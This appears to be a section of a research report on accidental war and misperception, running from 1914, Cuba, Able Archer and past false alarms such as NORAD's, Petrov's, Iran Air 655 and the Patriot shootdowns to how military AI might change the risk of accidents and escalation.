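The First World War was long the standard example of a war that nobody wanted, but modern research suggests that it began through deliberate choices (Quackenbush, 2023). A Bosnian Serb assassin killed the heir to the Austrian throne on 28 June 1914. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia a month later, Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July, and Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August. In the accidental version, politicians lost control of the decision because of alliances and railway timetables. Quackenbush observes that scholars still build theories of deterrence, bargaining and spirals on the idea of accidental war.

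Several facts support the modern view and indicate that governments were not rushing to shoot first out of fear. Trachtenberg argued that the Russian ministers who chose general mobilisation understood that it would almost certainly mean war. France's president, Raymond Poincaré, insisted on keeping French troops ten kilometres behind the border, so that no chance clash could make France look like the aggressor. Russia's mobilisation helped German leaders win over socialists and trade unionists, who would support only a defensive war. 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* concludes that in the last days of the crisis governments put the political need to look like the victim ahead of the military advantage of a sudden strike.

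Historians disagree more about whose choices mattered most. Those who blame Germany point to its willingness to fight long before 1914. *Beginning the Great War* (Cambridge University Press, 2014) recounts how the German chancellor told parliament in December 1912 that Germany could not let its Austrian ally suffer any humiliation, in words virtually dictated by the army's chief, Helmuth von Moltke. Trachtenberg accepts that German leaders were thinking about a preventive war. But according to a 2017 review of his work, published on H-Diplo, a network of diplomatic historians, he found many parallels in the thinking of Russian and French leaders, and so doubts that Germany was mainly responsible. Mombauer's review of the first hundred years of this debate, *Guilt or Responsibility?*, describes how heated it was again at the centenary.

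Misperception still plays a part in the modern account, but a different one. German leaders wanted to fight soon because they thought Russia's industry would make it too strong to beat. *Striking First* points out that they overestimated how fast Russia was developing, and that German military power was growing much faster than that of Russia's ally France. They also expected a short war, and the chancellor predicted "a brief storm". *Cult of the Offensive* (Van Evera, 1984) shows that the belief in a short war spread in Europe along with the generals' faith in attack.

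If this is right, 1914 was a deliberate war that rested partly on false beliefs. A hotline between Berlin and St Petersburg would probably not have prevented it, because the Germans had not mistaken an exercise for an attack. To correct their false beliefs, they would have needed a better forecast of the Russian economy and a better understanding of machine guns.

### Cuba, October 1962

The Soviet Union secretly placed nuclear missiles in Cuba in 1962. President Kennedy blockaded the island and demanded their removal. He and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, both wanted to avoid war, but on 27 October two incidents happened that neither had ordered.

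That morning a Soviet missile crew shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot, Rudolf Anderson. The flight was meant only to take photographs, but Soviet officers on the island expected an American attack and feared that the plane had found their positions. Two generals gave the order to fire when they could not reach their commander. Kennedy's advisers did not know that the generals had acted without authorisation from Moscow, and some thought the Kremlin had decided to escalate. A few days earlier the advisers had agreed that if the Soviets shot down a U-2, American aircraft would attack the missile site responsible. Kennedy decided to wait and give diplomacy more time. CNAS uses his decision as evidence that leaders tend to step back when the stakes are high.

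Meanwhile, American ships were hunting a Soviet submarine, B-59, in the Atlantic. They dropped small practice charges to signal it to surface. Washington had sent Moscow a description of this signal three days before, but the submariners later said it never reached them. The Americans did not know that B-59 carried a nuclear torpedo.

The crew of B-59 had lost contact with Moscow, the heat on board was terrible, and the charges sounded like an attack. Vadim Orlov, a signals intelligence officer on the submarine, recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might already have begun and told the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, happened to be on board and helped calm him down. The submarine then surfaced.

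Other submariners doubt that Savitsky gave this order. In Arkhipov's account, the dangerous moment came after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low over it, firing their guns and dropping flares. In both versions, an American move meant to make the submarine identify itself looked like an attack to its captain for a time.

Reiter thinks the whole crisis was much less dangerous than people believe, because leaders had the motivation and the ability to control the risk. That describes Kennedy well, since he had advisers, hours to think and an obvious reason to wait. The officers of B-59 had none of these, and neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev could have stopped them in time. If the officers had fired, the two leaders might still have prevented a wider war, but only after a nuclear explosion among American ships.

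Leaders may have been careful because they feared accidents. Kennedy had recently read Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August*, which portrays the statesmen of 1914 as blundering into war, and he told his brother he did not want to repeat their mistakes. If modern historians are right about 1914, the book is misleading, though the lesson he drew from it was useful. This complicates the sceptics' case, since accidental wars may be rare partly because leaders believe they could easily happen.

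### Able Archer, November 1983

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, a yearly exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. NATO moved no armies for it and did not intend to attack anyone, but the year had already been tense. A Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner in September, killing all 269 people on board, and the United States was about to station new nuclear missiles in West Germany. Since 1981 the KGB had told its officers abroad to look for signs that the West was preparing a surprise nuclear attack.

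The main evidence that the exercise frightened the Soviets comes from Western intelligence and from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. He described urgent telegrams from Moscow that wrongly reported an alert at American bases. American intelligence found that Soviet air force units in East Germany and Poland had gone on higher alert, and that some had prepared to use nuclear weapons. In 1990 the US president's intelligence advisory board concluded that the United States might have unknowingly put its relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger". The government released the report only in 2015.

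The sceptics also have good evidence. In a 1984 estimate, American intelligence analysts judged that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), by the historian Simon Miles, draws on archives in former Warsaw Pact countries and argues that Soviet-bloc intelligence knew the exercise was only a drill. The Cold War historian Vojtech Mastny also doubted that the exercise had brought the two sides close to war.

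Both accounts could be partly true, because air force units can go on alert as a precaution while their political leaders remain fairly calm. Researchers can't settle the question until they see the Soviet military's records, most of which remain closed. Until then, Able Archer is weak evidence that a misreading nearly caused a war, but somewhat better evidence that an exercise can set off an alert on the other side.

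Leonard Perroots, an American general in charge of air force intelligence in Europe, noticed the Soviet activity and advised against raising the American alert in response. The advisory board thought that he and his colleagues had been right by instinct, since they had no idea how worried the Soviet side might be. An American alert would have been an ordinary restraint manoeuvre, but it would have looked like confirmation to a Soviet officer who already suspected that the exercise was cover for an attack.

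### The missile that India fired by mistake

On 9 March 2022 an Indian air force unit accidentally launched a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile into Pakistan. The missile was unarmed. It flew more than 100 kilometres over Pakistani territory and crashed near the town of Mian Channu, damaging property but hurting nobody. India waited two days before publicly admitting the launch, which it blamed on a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. An inquiry then found that three officers had not followed standard procedures, and the government dismissed them.

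Pakistan's air force had tracked the missile, so its commanders knew it came from India but not why it had been launched. Bloomberg reported that they prepared to fire a similar missile back, then held off because something about the launch seemed wrong. A single missile without a warhead, aimed at nothing important, made little sense as an attack. Relations were also unusually quiet, because the two armies had renewed their ceasefire in Kashmir a year earlier and it was holding. Pakistan protested and asked for a joint investigation, but India did not agree to one.

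Two nuclear-armed rivals might not absorb an accident like this so easily during a crisis. Three years earlier, India and Pakistan had been bombing each other's territory. On 27 February 2019, during an air battle with Pakistan, an Indian air defence crew mistook one of its own helicopters for an enemy aircraft and shot it down, killing the six people on board and a civilian on the ground. The crew would have been much less likely to make that mistake on an ordinary day. In May 2025, India deliberately fired BrahMos missiles at Pakistani air bases. If one had gone astray that week, Pakistani commanders would have had no reason to suspect an accident. Reiter is right that the two governments kept the 2025 fighting limited, but as far as anyone knows, they did not have to interpret an accidental missile launch at the same time.

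### What can we learn from wars that didn't happen?

A near miss is an event that could have led to fighting or a wider war but did not. B-59 is the clearest of these examples. Pessimists say that only luck prevented a nuclear explosion, while optimists reply that the navy had more than one senior officer on board and that they talked each other out of a mistake.

Researchers who study industrial accidents have a similar disagreement. According to normal accidents theory, which the political scientist Scott Sagan applied to nuclear weapons, small failures in complicated, fast-moving systems will sometimes combine in unforeseen ways, and extra safety devices can add to the complication. Other researchers think well-run organisations can keep serious accidents extremely rare through training, backups and a habit of reporting mistakes. Bratton (2024), in *Accidental Escalation and Future of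 War and Peace*, criticised a book on automation and war for not engaging with Sagan's work. John Steinbruner, a scholar of nuclear command systems, took the more pessimistic view that overwhelming deterrence carries some built-in risk of accidental catastrophe.

A simple calculation shows how much we can learn from a near miss. Suppose a safeguard fails either half the time or once in a hundred times, and we think the two are equally likely. If it works once, the chance that it is the kind that fails half the time drops from 50 per cent to 34. If it works five times in a row, that chance drops to 3 per cent. A long run of successes is therefore reassuring, provided that the same safeguard produced all of them. In the cases above, the safeguards were a president's patience, an argument on a submarine, a general's instinct and the suspicions of Pakistani commanders. We have seen each of these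 succeed only once, which is weak evidence that it is reliable.

The long peace between nuclear powers has the same limitation. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, so for 77 years at least two rivals have had nuclear weapons and not used them on each other. The table shows how likely such a run would be if the chance of nuclear war were the same every year.

| Chance of nuclear war each year | Chance of 77 years without one |
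|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% |
| 1% | 46% |
| 2% | 21% |
| 5% | 2% |

Because there has been no nuclear war so far, we can be fairly confident that the risk has not averaged 5 per cent a year. But the same record does much less to distinguish a risk of 0.1 per cent from one of 1 per cent, which is a huge difference when the risk is nuclear war. Someone who began by thinking these two figures equally likely should now think the lower one only about twice as likely. The record may be even weaker evidence than this suggests, since a big enough war would have left few people to study it.

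The list of near misses is also incomplete. The public did not hear Orlov's story about the torpedo until 2002, forty years after the incident, so governments may well still be keeping incidents from the past two decades secret. Some cases on the list may not belong there, because people like stories in which one man saves the world and repeat them without checking. Several of the best-known cases were false alarms from warning systems, such as the one the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided not to believe in September 1983.

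Allison reports that people who play American or Chinese leaders in war games are repeatedly surprised by how easily a small incident grows into a large war. But designers often start these games with an incident because they want to study escalation, and the players, who lose nothing if they get it wrong, have been much less careful than real governments.

Misreading has contributed to wars. The strongest examples are the German beliefs about Russia in 1914 and the American dismissal of China's warning in 1950. In both, governments were wrong about big questions they had weeks or years to consider, such as how strong a rival would become or whether it was bluffing. Wars that began because somebody misread a patrol, an exercise or a stray missile are much harder to find. Reiter's count and Trachtenberg's work are together strong evidence that such wars are at least very rare.

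The claim that misreading makes accidents more likely has better support. The Soviet generals in Cuba and the Indian air defence crew in 2019 both fired because they expected an attack, and people died as a result. It is less certain whether misreading also makes an accident more likely to spread. Kennedy's advisers misread the loss of the U-2 and had already agreed on a military response, but he overruled them. We can only guess what would have happened under a more impatient president. Reiter's finding also covers only large wars. The databases that he and Lindley used count a conflict as a war only if it causes about a thousand battle deaths, so an accident could lead to a week of deadly skirmishes and never appear in them.

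## What went wrong in earlier automated warning and weapon systems?

Armed forces have used computers to warn of attack since the early Cold War. Official inquiries into several of the worst errors are detailed enough to separate machine errors from crew errors. None of the systems involved used machine learning, but like military AI today, they all put software between a sensor and the people who had to decide how to respond.

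### Two American false alarms

NORAD, a joint US and Canadian command, watched for missile attacks on North America. Its satellites detected the heat of rocket motors, and its radars tracked the missiles themselves. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), who investigated the system for the Senate, explained in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that each kind of sensor served as a check on the other.

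On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed an all-out Soviet attack. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) reports that operators had seen false warnings before, but this one had every sign of a real attack. According to the National Security Archive, the screens showed 1,400 missiles. Bomber crews boarded their aircraft, missile crews went on the highest alert, NORAD sent up ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president. Meanwhile, officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. The check took six minutes according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, and three according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*.

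NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow passed into the live warning display. This account, from the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), corrects newspaper reports that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. The simulation was designed to look convincing, so the crew could not have dismissed the false attack by its appearance. NORAD then built a separate test centre for $16 million, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit for Congress.

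The alarm of 3 June 1980 looked much less convincing. At 2:26 a.m. a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The duty officers phoned NORAD, which had detected nothing, but they still ordered the bomber crews to start their engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and soon afterwards the Pentagon's screens showed missiles from submarines. Hart and Goldwater found that every command post disbelieved the warning within minutes, because the sensors showed no launches, the numbers followed no pattern expected of an attack, and different command posts saw different attacks. Even so, an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat, because the take-off was part of a procedure already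 under way.

The false warning came from a message that NORAD constantly sent to other command posts to check that its lines were working. The message had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip changed some of the zeros to twos. NORAD's officers could not see the false attack because they had no display of outgoing messages. The same thing happened three days later, when engineers ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. NORAD then changed the test message, added error checks and gave its officers a display of outgoing messages. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers to compare NORAD's warning with sensor data before alerting the bombers, at least under most conditions.

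One of these alarms nearly reached the president. Robert Gates, later secretary of defence, recalled that President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was told by phone at three in the morning that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. In a second call, the number rose to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from phoning Carter, who would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation, when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive dates the incident to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to June 1980.

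Most alarms ended much earlier. By Hart and Goldwater's count, duty officers held 147 conferences from January 1979 to June 1980 about detected objects that might have threatened North America. Only four went to the next stage, which brought in senior commanders, and none went to the last, which would have brought in the president. One of the four began in March 1980, when the Soviet Union launched missiles from submarines for training. William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, told him in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) that the area where one might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Another began when a radar misidentified a falling rocket body as a missile off Oregon. Odom took that call at home at four in the morning and said it made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's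 *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

### Petrov's alarm, September 1983

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched five land-based missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, refused to report the warning as a confirmed attack. According to Arab News, he reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds or thousands of missiles. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches.

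Petrov had only minutes to decide, because a land-based missile would have taken about half an hour to arrive and Soviet leaders would have needed much of that time themselves. His reasoning was sensible but could have been wrong, since an attacker might fire a few missiles at command posts first. *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare* (Kania, 2018) calls his decision a guess based on gut instinct. He also broke protocol, and he thought nobody would have objected if he had passed the alarm on.

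The evidence does not establish that Petrov prevented a nuclear strike, though Arab News credits him with doing so. He could not launch missiles. Had he reported an attack, his superiors would still have had to believe him, and Soviet ground radars would have failed to confirm the report some minutes later. But his superiors might have been more willing than usual to believe him. The alarm came weeks before Able Archer, and a speech published by the National Security Archive (2018) shows that watching for a surprise attack was already the KGB's main task.

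### Why is the same alarm more dangerous in a crisis?

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a belief after new evidence. Take an invented sensor that detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of quiet days, or about once in three years. If *p* is the chance of an attack that day, as judged before the alarm, the chance after the alarm is

0.99*p* / (0.99*p* + 0.001(1 − *p*))

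In quiet times an officer might put the chance of an attack on any given day at 1 in 100,000. Over ten million such days there would be 100 attacks, of which the sensor would detect 99, and about 10,000 false alarms. The chance that any one alarm signals a real attack is therefore only about 1 per cent.

If a crisis raised *p* to 1 in 100, there would be 1,000 attacks over 100,000 such days. The sensor would detect 990 of them and give only 99 false alarms, so the same alarm would now mean a 91 per cent chance of attack.

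A second sensor of the same quality helps a great deal if it works independently and stays silent:

| Chance of attack before the alarm | After one sensor's alarm | If a second sensor stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 9% |

In the earlier example of two frightened states, striking first was the better choice if the chance of an enemy attack was above 57 per cent, or above 40 per cent with a better weapon for surprise attack. After an alarm in quiet times, the officer's estimate of that chance is still far below both thresholds, but after an alarm in the crisis it is far above them. If a second sensor then detects nothing, his estimate falls back below both. The satellites and radars did roughly the same for NORAD. Petrov's argument could lower the estimate without a second sensor. If only one real attack in a hundred would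 begin with so few missiles, but nearly every false alarm would look like that, then seeing five missiles lowers the chance that the attack is real about as much as a second sensor that detects nothing.

The officer who puts the chance of an attack at 91 per cent has reasoned correctly from his starting figure of 1 in 100. But that figure is a judgement about the enemy's intentions, and he can't use the sensor to check it. If the enemy was only holding an exercise, the officer misread it and then received a false alarm, and together these made him nearly certain of an attack that isn't coming.

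Crises are short, so this sensor would have only about a 1.4 per cent chance of giving a false alarm during a two-week crisis. That offers some protection, but it also means that a warning system can pass its test many times in peacetime without anyone learning how its crew would treat an alarm during a confrontation.

### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iranian airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Seven minutes later the cruiser shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

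The ship's Aegis system, which tracked aircraft and directed missiles, recorded the flight correctly. Its tapes show an airliner transmitting a civilian identification code and climbing from take-off until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet. But the captain, Will Rogers, believed an F-14 fighter was diving towards his ship. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) traces how this belief formed.

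The mistake began when an operator checking the aircraft's identification briefly received a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The code may have come from a military aircraft still on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because his equipment kept checking the same area unless he moved the setting by hand, and unusual atmospheric conditions were carrying radio signals further than normal. He announced an F-14, and a colleague put that label on the large screen in front of Captain Rogers. One officer jumped up and said that it might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge the warning, but the F-14 label stayed on the screen.

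Then a petty officer began to report that the aircraft was descending, eventually shouting, although his own screen would have shown it climbing. Rogers's adviser on air threats passed the reports on without checking his own screen. The large displays did not show altitude, so Rogers could not easily see the error, and he was mostly watching the gunboats. He had about three minutes and 40 seconds to decide after learning of the aircraft, and less than a minute once it was within ten miles.

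Investigators disagreed about why the crew thought the airliner was descending. Navy medical officers suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who is convinced of what is happening rejects data that don't fit. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes the mistake to a change in track numbers. Aegis had given the airliner a new number and reassigned the old one to an American jet elsewhere over the Gulf. When Rogers asked about the old number, his crew correctly replied that the aircraft with that number was descending at 450 knots. Both explanations may be right, since a crew that expected an attack would have had little reason to question the answer.

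The inquiry into the shooting down of the airliner found that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and that its crew supplied the wrong identification. This contradicts Kania's claim that Aegis misidentified the airliner and that the crew trusted it too much. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone. But Aegis reused track numbers and left altitude off its main display, which made such mistakes easier, so its design was partly to blame.

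It was the captain of another ship, the frigate USS Sides, who trusted Aegis too much. He watched the aircraft climb, detected no signals from a fighter's radar and judged that it was an airliner. But he assumed that Aegis gave the Vincennes a better picture than his own, so he did not pass on his judgement.

American commanders also disagreed about whether the false reports that the airliner was descending mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last one might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought Rogers would probably have fired anyway, because an unidentified aircraft was approaching during a battle and had not answered warnings. Crowe put most of the blame on Iran for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight. Because the American military was judging its own officers, its findings about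 radar data are more convincing than its findings about blame.

The Vincennes crew had reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence had warned of one around the 4 July holiday, Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and an Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly attacked an American frigate, USS Stark, the year before. Bayes' rule allows people to take such expectations into account when they weigh a sensor reading, but it assumes they have read the sensor correctly. The crew's expectations seem to have changed what they thought the sensor showed.

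### The Patriot errors of 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system that can shoot down missiles and aircraft. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq it was mainly used to stop ballistic missiles, though its crews could also defend themselves against missiles that home in on radars.

On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as a radar-seeking missile. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide, and fired, killing both airmen. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) found that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because its flight path was changing.

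Unlike on the Vincennes, the computer was wrong and the crew trusted it. The British inquiry also found many other causes. The computer's definition of a radar-seeking missile was very broad, because its designers had based it on weapons from all over the world instead of those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's identification equipment had failed, probably without warning the aircrew. The battery lacked the codes for a second identification method that might have worked. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew saw little of the wider air picture. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and had been taught little about recognising false alarms.

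In a second incident, a Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 that it had classified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. In a third, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another American fighter, whose pilot thought the battery was an enemy's and attacked its radar. Fox News reported that all three happened in March and April.

When friendly aircraft far outnumber enemy missiles, even a low error rate can make most missile warnings false. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in 30 days, while Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If a computer had wrongly classified just one mission in 1,000 as a missile, it would have produced 41 false warnings alongside the nine real ones, so more than four in five would have been wrong. The actual crews did far better than this, but they still shot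 down two friendly aircraft while engaging nine enemy missiles.

The Board also found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic, which would suit a heavy missile attack but not skies full of friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control. However, a crew that stops to question each symbol may be too slow when many missiles arrive together. Crews would also need different practice. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to follow other air traffic had "atrophied". Experiments on automation bias have since examined how well people catch a machine's errors under more controlled conditions.

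### Were these accidents bound to happen?

The sociologist Charles Perrow set out normal accidents theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984), arguing that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are complex, meaning that their parts can affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators can't quickly understand. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one step follows another so fast that people have little chance to intervene. Scott Sagan added in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that military organisations often learn poorly from accidents because they have reasons to hide or explain away their failures.

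The more hopeful view comes from Todd La Porte and colleagues at Berkeley, who studied organisations that did dangerous work with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They found that these organisations relied on training and backups, and also let junior staff stop an operation that looked wrong. On this view, discipline can offset much of the risk that complexity creates.

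The cause of the June 1980 alarm favours Perrow's argument, since a message meant to show that the warning system worked produced a false warning. The response favours his critics, because crews could check the alarm against independent sensors, and senior people still had to make several decisions before a missile could be launched. In Perrow's terms, the system was complex but not tightly coupled throughout.

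GAO judged in 1981 that the alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 had been preventable. Each particular fault could have been prevented, but four years later GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* reported that false events had not stopped. Defence Secretary Harold Brown had told Carter to prepare for another unrelated malfunction, but promised that "human safeguards" would prevent any irreversible action. Sagan objected that Brown's confidence rested on favourable conditions, and that officers might have launched the bombers or done something worse if the alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious confrontation.

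Petrov's case gives neither side much support. The Soviet warning system failed in a way its designers had not prevented, but Petrov caught the error by breaking his organisation's rules. The organisations La Porte describes encourage people to speak up, whereas Petrov thought another officer would have passed on the alarm.

The Vincennes case is harder for the optimists to explain. Fogarty's inquiry rated the ship's training and readiness as satisfactory, yet a stray signal, a fixed setting and a reused number misled its crew within minutes. But the crew would have seen that the plane was climbing if they had looked at the right screen. They had also recently rearranged their duties, putting an inexperienced officer in a post that should have provided a second check.

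The Tornado case also looks like one of Perrow's accidents because the inquiry listed many causes, but some of the faults were visible and predictable. The Defense Science Board noted that the main friend-or-foe system had performed poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. This supports Sagan's point about poor learning more than Perrow's claim that such accidents are unavoidable.

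Crews had much less time in the fatal cases than in the others. The crews at NORAD had several minutes, an independent source of information and no authority to launch nuclear weapons themselves. The crews in the Gulf and Kuwait had about a minute, thought their lives were at risk and could fire. Discipline seems to work much better under NORAD's conditions, although the alarms of 1979 and 1980 did not occur during a direct confrontation with the Soviet Union. False warnings also occurred during the Cuban missile crisis, some involving NORAD, but they remained almost unknown for many years, according to the National Security Archive.

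Governments partly choose how much time they have to judge whether an alarm is real. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer who studied nuclear command, argued that American plans to launch missiles before Soviet ones landed had weakened the older safeguard of waiting for confirmation of an attack. In the 1980s the Soviet Union developed a semi-automatic system called Perimeter. If it lost contact with political and military leaders and detected nuclear explosions, a few officers in a bunker could order a retaliatory launch. This may have made it safer for Soviet leaders to wait out a doubtful alarm, because their deaths would no longer have prevented retaliation. But it left the final decision to those officers, who would have had to rely heavily on information from the system.

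## How does AI change the risk of an accident or a misreading?

### Less time to decide, or more

Faster software can give people more time to think in a crisis. Suppose a missile will land in 15 minutes and analysts need six minutes to work out what the sensors have detected. Software that does this in one minute leaves the commander 14 minutes instead of nine. He can use the extra five to check other sensors, as NORAD's officers did in 1979. Horowitz uses the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between quick, instinctive judgement and slow, deliberate reasoning, and suggests that faster detection would allow more of the slow kind.

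But armies also want AI so that they can act before an enemy can respond. A government facing such an army may fear that it will lose a conventional war, or that its leaders will be killed, before it can decide carefully whether to use nuclear weapons. It may then plan to launch as soon as its sensors report an attack, or allow local commanders to launch without asking the capital. Both policies remove checks that kept earlier false alarms from leading to a launch. Hypersonic missiles create similar pressure, but Horowitz thinks AI adds another danger, because people in a hurry may also rely on the machine instead of their own judgement.

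*Preventing a flash war*, from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, gives the example of an AI system warning that Russian tanks are crossing the Suwalki Gap, a strip of land on the border between Poland and Lithuania, and listing several possible responses. The commanders have only minutes, so they can't verify the report or consult their existing plans. They would probably choose from the list, and their approval would add little to the software's output.

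The speed of AI can raise or lower both the chance of an accident and the chance that it spreads. Past false alarms and mistaken shootdowns suggest that time matters, but there is much less evidence about how armed forces will use the minutes that AI saves them. Horowitz doubts that faster conventional war changes much about nuclear use, because states already plan to use nuclear weapons in short, stressful situations when the conventional fighting has gone badly.

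### When machines react to each other

Two systems can each work as designed and together produce a result that neither owner wants. An engineer who tested either one alone might find nothing wrong with it. Suppose two countries use software to manage drones along their border, and each program keeps a quarter more drones there than it counts on the other side. If one country starts with 10, the other sends 12 or 13, the first raises its number to about 16, and after ten replies one side has about 93. Officers who reviewed the numbers once a day would take ten days to reach that point, and somebody would probably notice, but programs that adjusted them every minute would take ten minutes.

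Something like this happened on the American stock market on 6 May 2010. A large sale of futures contracts, which are bets on future share prices, set off selling by high-frequency trading programs. The programs passed the contracts rapidly back and forth, and prices fell further. Human investors saw the fall and sold too, which deepened it. At its lowest the Dow Jones index was down more than 9 per cent, and shares briefly lost about a trillion dollars in value. Investigators blamed the trading programs for much of this "flash crash", though people still dispute its exact cause. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law warns of a "flash war", in which opposing military systems would escalate in the same way.

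The comparison with automated trading is useful but limited. A stock exchange can stop all trading, but nobody has the authority to stop both sides in a battle. Trading programs surprised the people who ran them even though they worked under fixed rules, so military programs might be even less predictable when an enemy is trying to confuse them. On the other hand, a trading program can sell a contract in a fraction of a second, while ships and aircraft take minutes or hours to move, and much military AI only advises people.

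Interaction of this kind would mainly raise the chance that an accident spreads, because one system's mistake could provoke several rounds of replies before anyone stopped them. The main evidence for this so far is the analogy. The first drone war between India and Pakistan, in May 2025, was much slower. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) reports that a night of Pakistani drone attacks led to Indian drone attacks the next morning, and that officials held press briefings between rounds.

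### Unfamiliar conditions

Machine-learning systems often fail in conditions that their training examples did not cover. Most of what armed forces record about their rivals comes from peacetime. In a crisis, a state that fears an attack but does not plan one may scatter its aircraft to backup airfields and move its missile launchers out of their bases. A system with few examples of this behaviour could easily classify it as preparation for an attack.

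The effect could be large. Suppose the invented sensor from the earlier example, which gives a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of quiet days, does so on 2 per cent of them in a crisis without anyone knowing. The chance of at least one false alarm in a two-week crisis rises from 1.4 per cent to about 25 per cent. If an officer already puts the chance of an attack that day at 1 in 100 and trusts the peacetime error rate, an alarm will lead them to raise it to 91 per cent. The correct figure is 33 per cent, because over 100,000 such days the sensor would detect 990 real attacks and give 1,980 false alarms. With the payoffs used earlier, a government would strike first if it believed the officer's figure, but would wait if it knew the correct one.

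AI raises the chance of an accident when it meets conditions it was not prepared for, and there is good evidence that software fails in this way. The Patriot computer that mistook a British Tornado for a missile did not use machine learning, but it had a similar fault because its designers had not tailored it to Iraq's weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) add in *Delegating Destruction* that machine-learning systems are especially opaque, so their errors may be harder to foresee than those of older software with fixed rules. No one knows how often such errors would occur in a real crisis.

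### Deception

An enemy can also create false readings on purpose. Horowitz lists several ways, such as tampering with the data a system learns from, breaking into the system, or feeding it misleading signals. A third state or a terrorist group that wanted two rivals to fight could also try to make one rival's warning system report an attack by the other.

Armed forces have always tried to fool each other's sensors, and India and Pakistan did so in May 2025. Indian newspapers reported that most of Pakistan's drones were cheap and basic, and the Stimson Center suggests they may have served to clutter Indian radars and test air defences. India seems to have used target drones as decoys. Both sides were probably trying to get weapons past the other's defences or find out where they were. But an operator looking at a screen full of decoys is more likely to mistake a small attack for a large one.

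AI may also weaken the protection that a second sensor gives. NORAD's satellites and radars could check each other because they worked in different ways. If the same program interprets the data from both, one trick might fool both. If this happens to the officer in the example, who starts from a 1-in-100 chance of attack, and he still trusts the peacetime error rate and assumes that the two alarms are independent, he will calculate a 99.99 per cent chance of a real attack. Deception therefore makes a serious misreading more likely and can make it very convincing. There is strong evidence that people can deceive machines, but nobody is known to have started a war this way.

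### Did a person decide this?

A manoeuvre meant to show restraint works only if the rival can tell who ordered it and why. If a crewed ship turns sharply towards another, the other captain can assume that a person chose to turn, perhaps by mistake. If an uncrewed ship does it, the cause could be an order from the capital, a choice by the software or a fault. Horowitz points out that outsiders can't observe how much autonomy a system has, and that it is hard to convince anyone that a software error was unintended. After India's stray missile in 2022, the government could at least name a procedure that three officers had broken. To prove a software fault, a government might have to reveal how its weapons work, and its rival could still suspect that it had forged the records.

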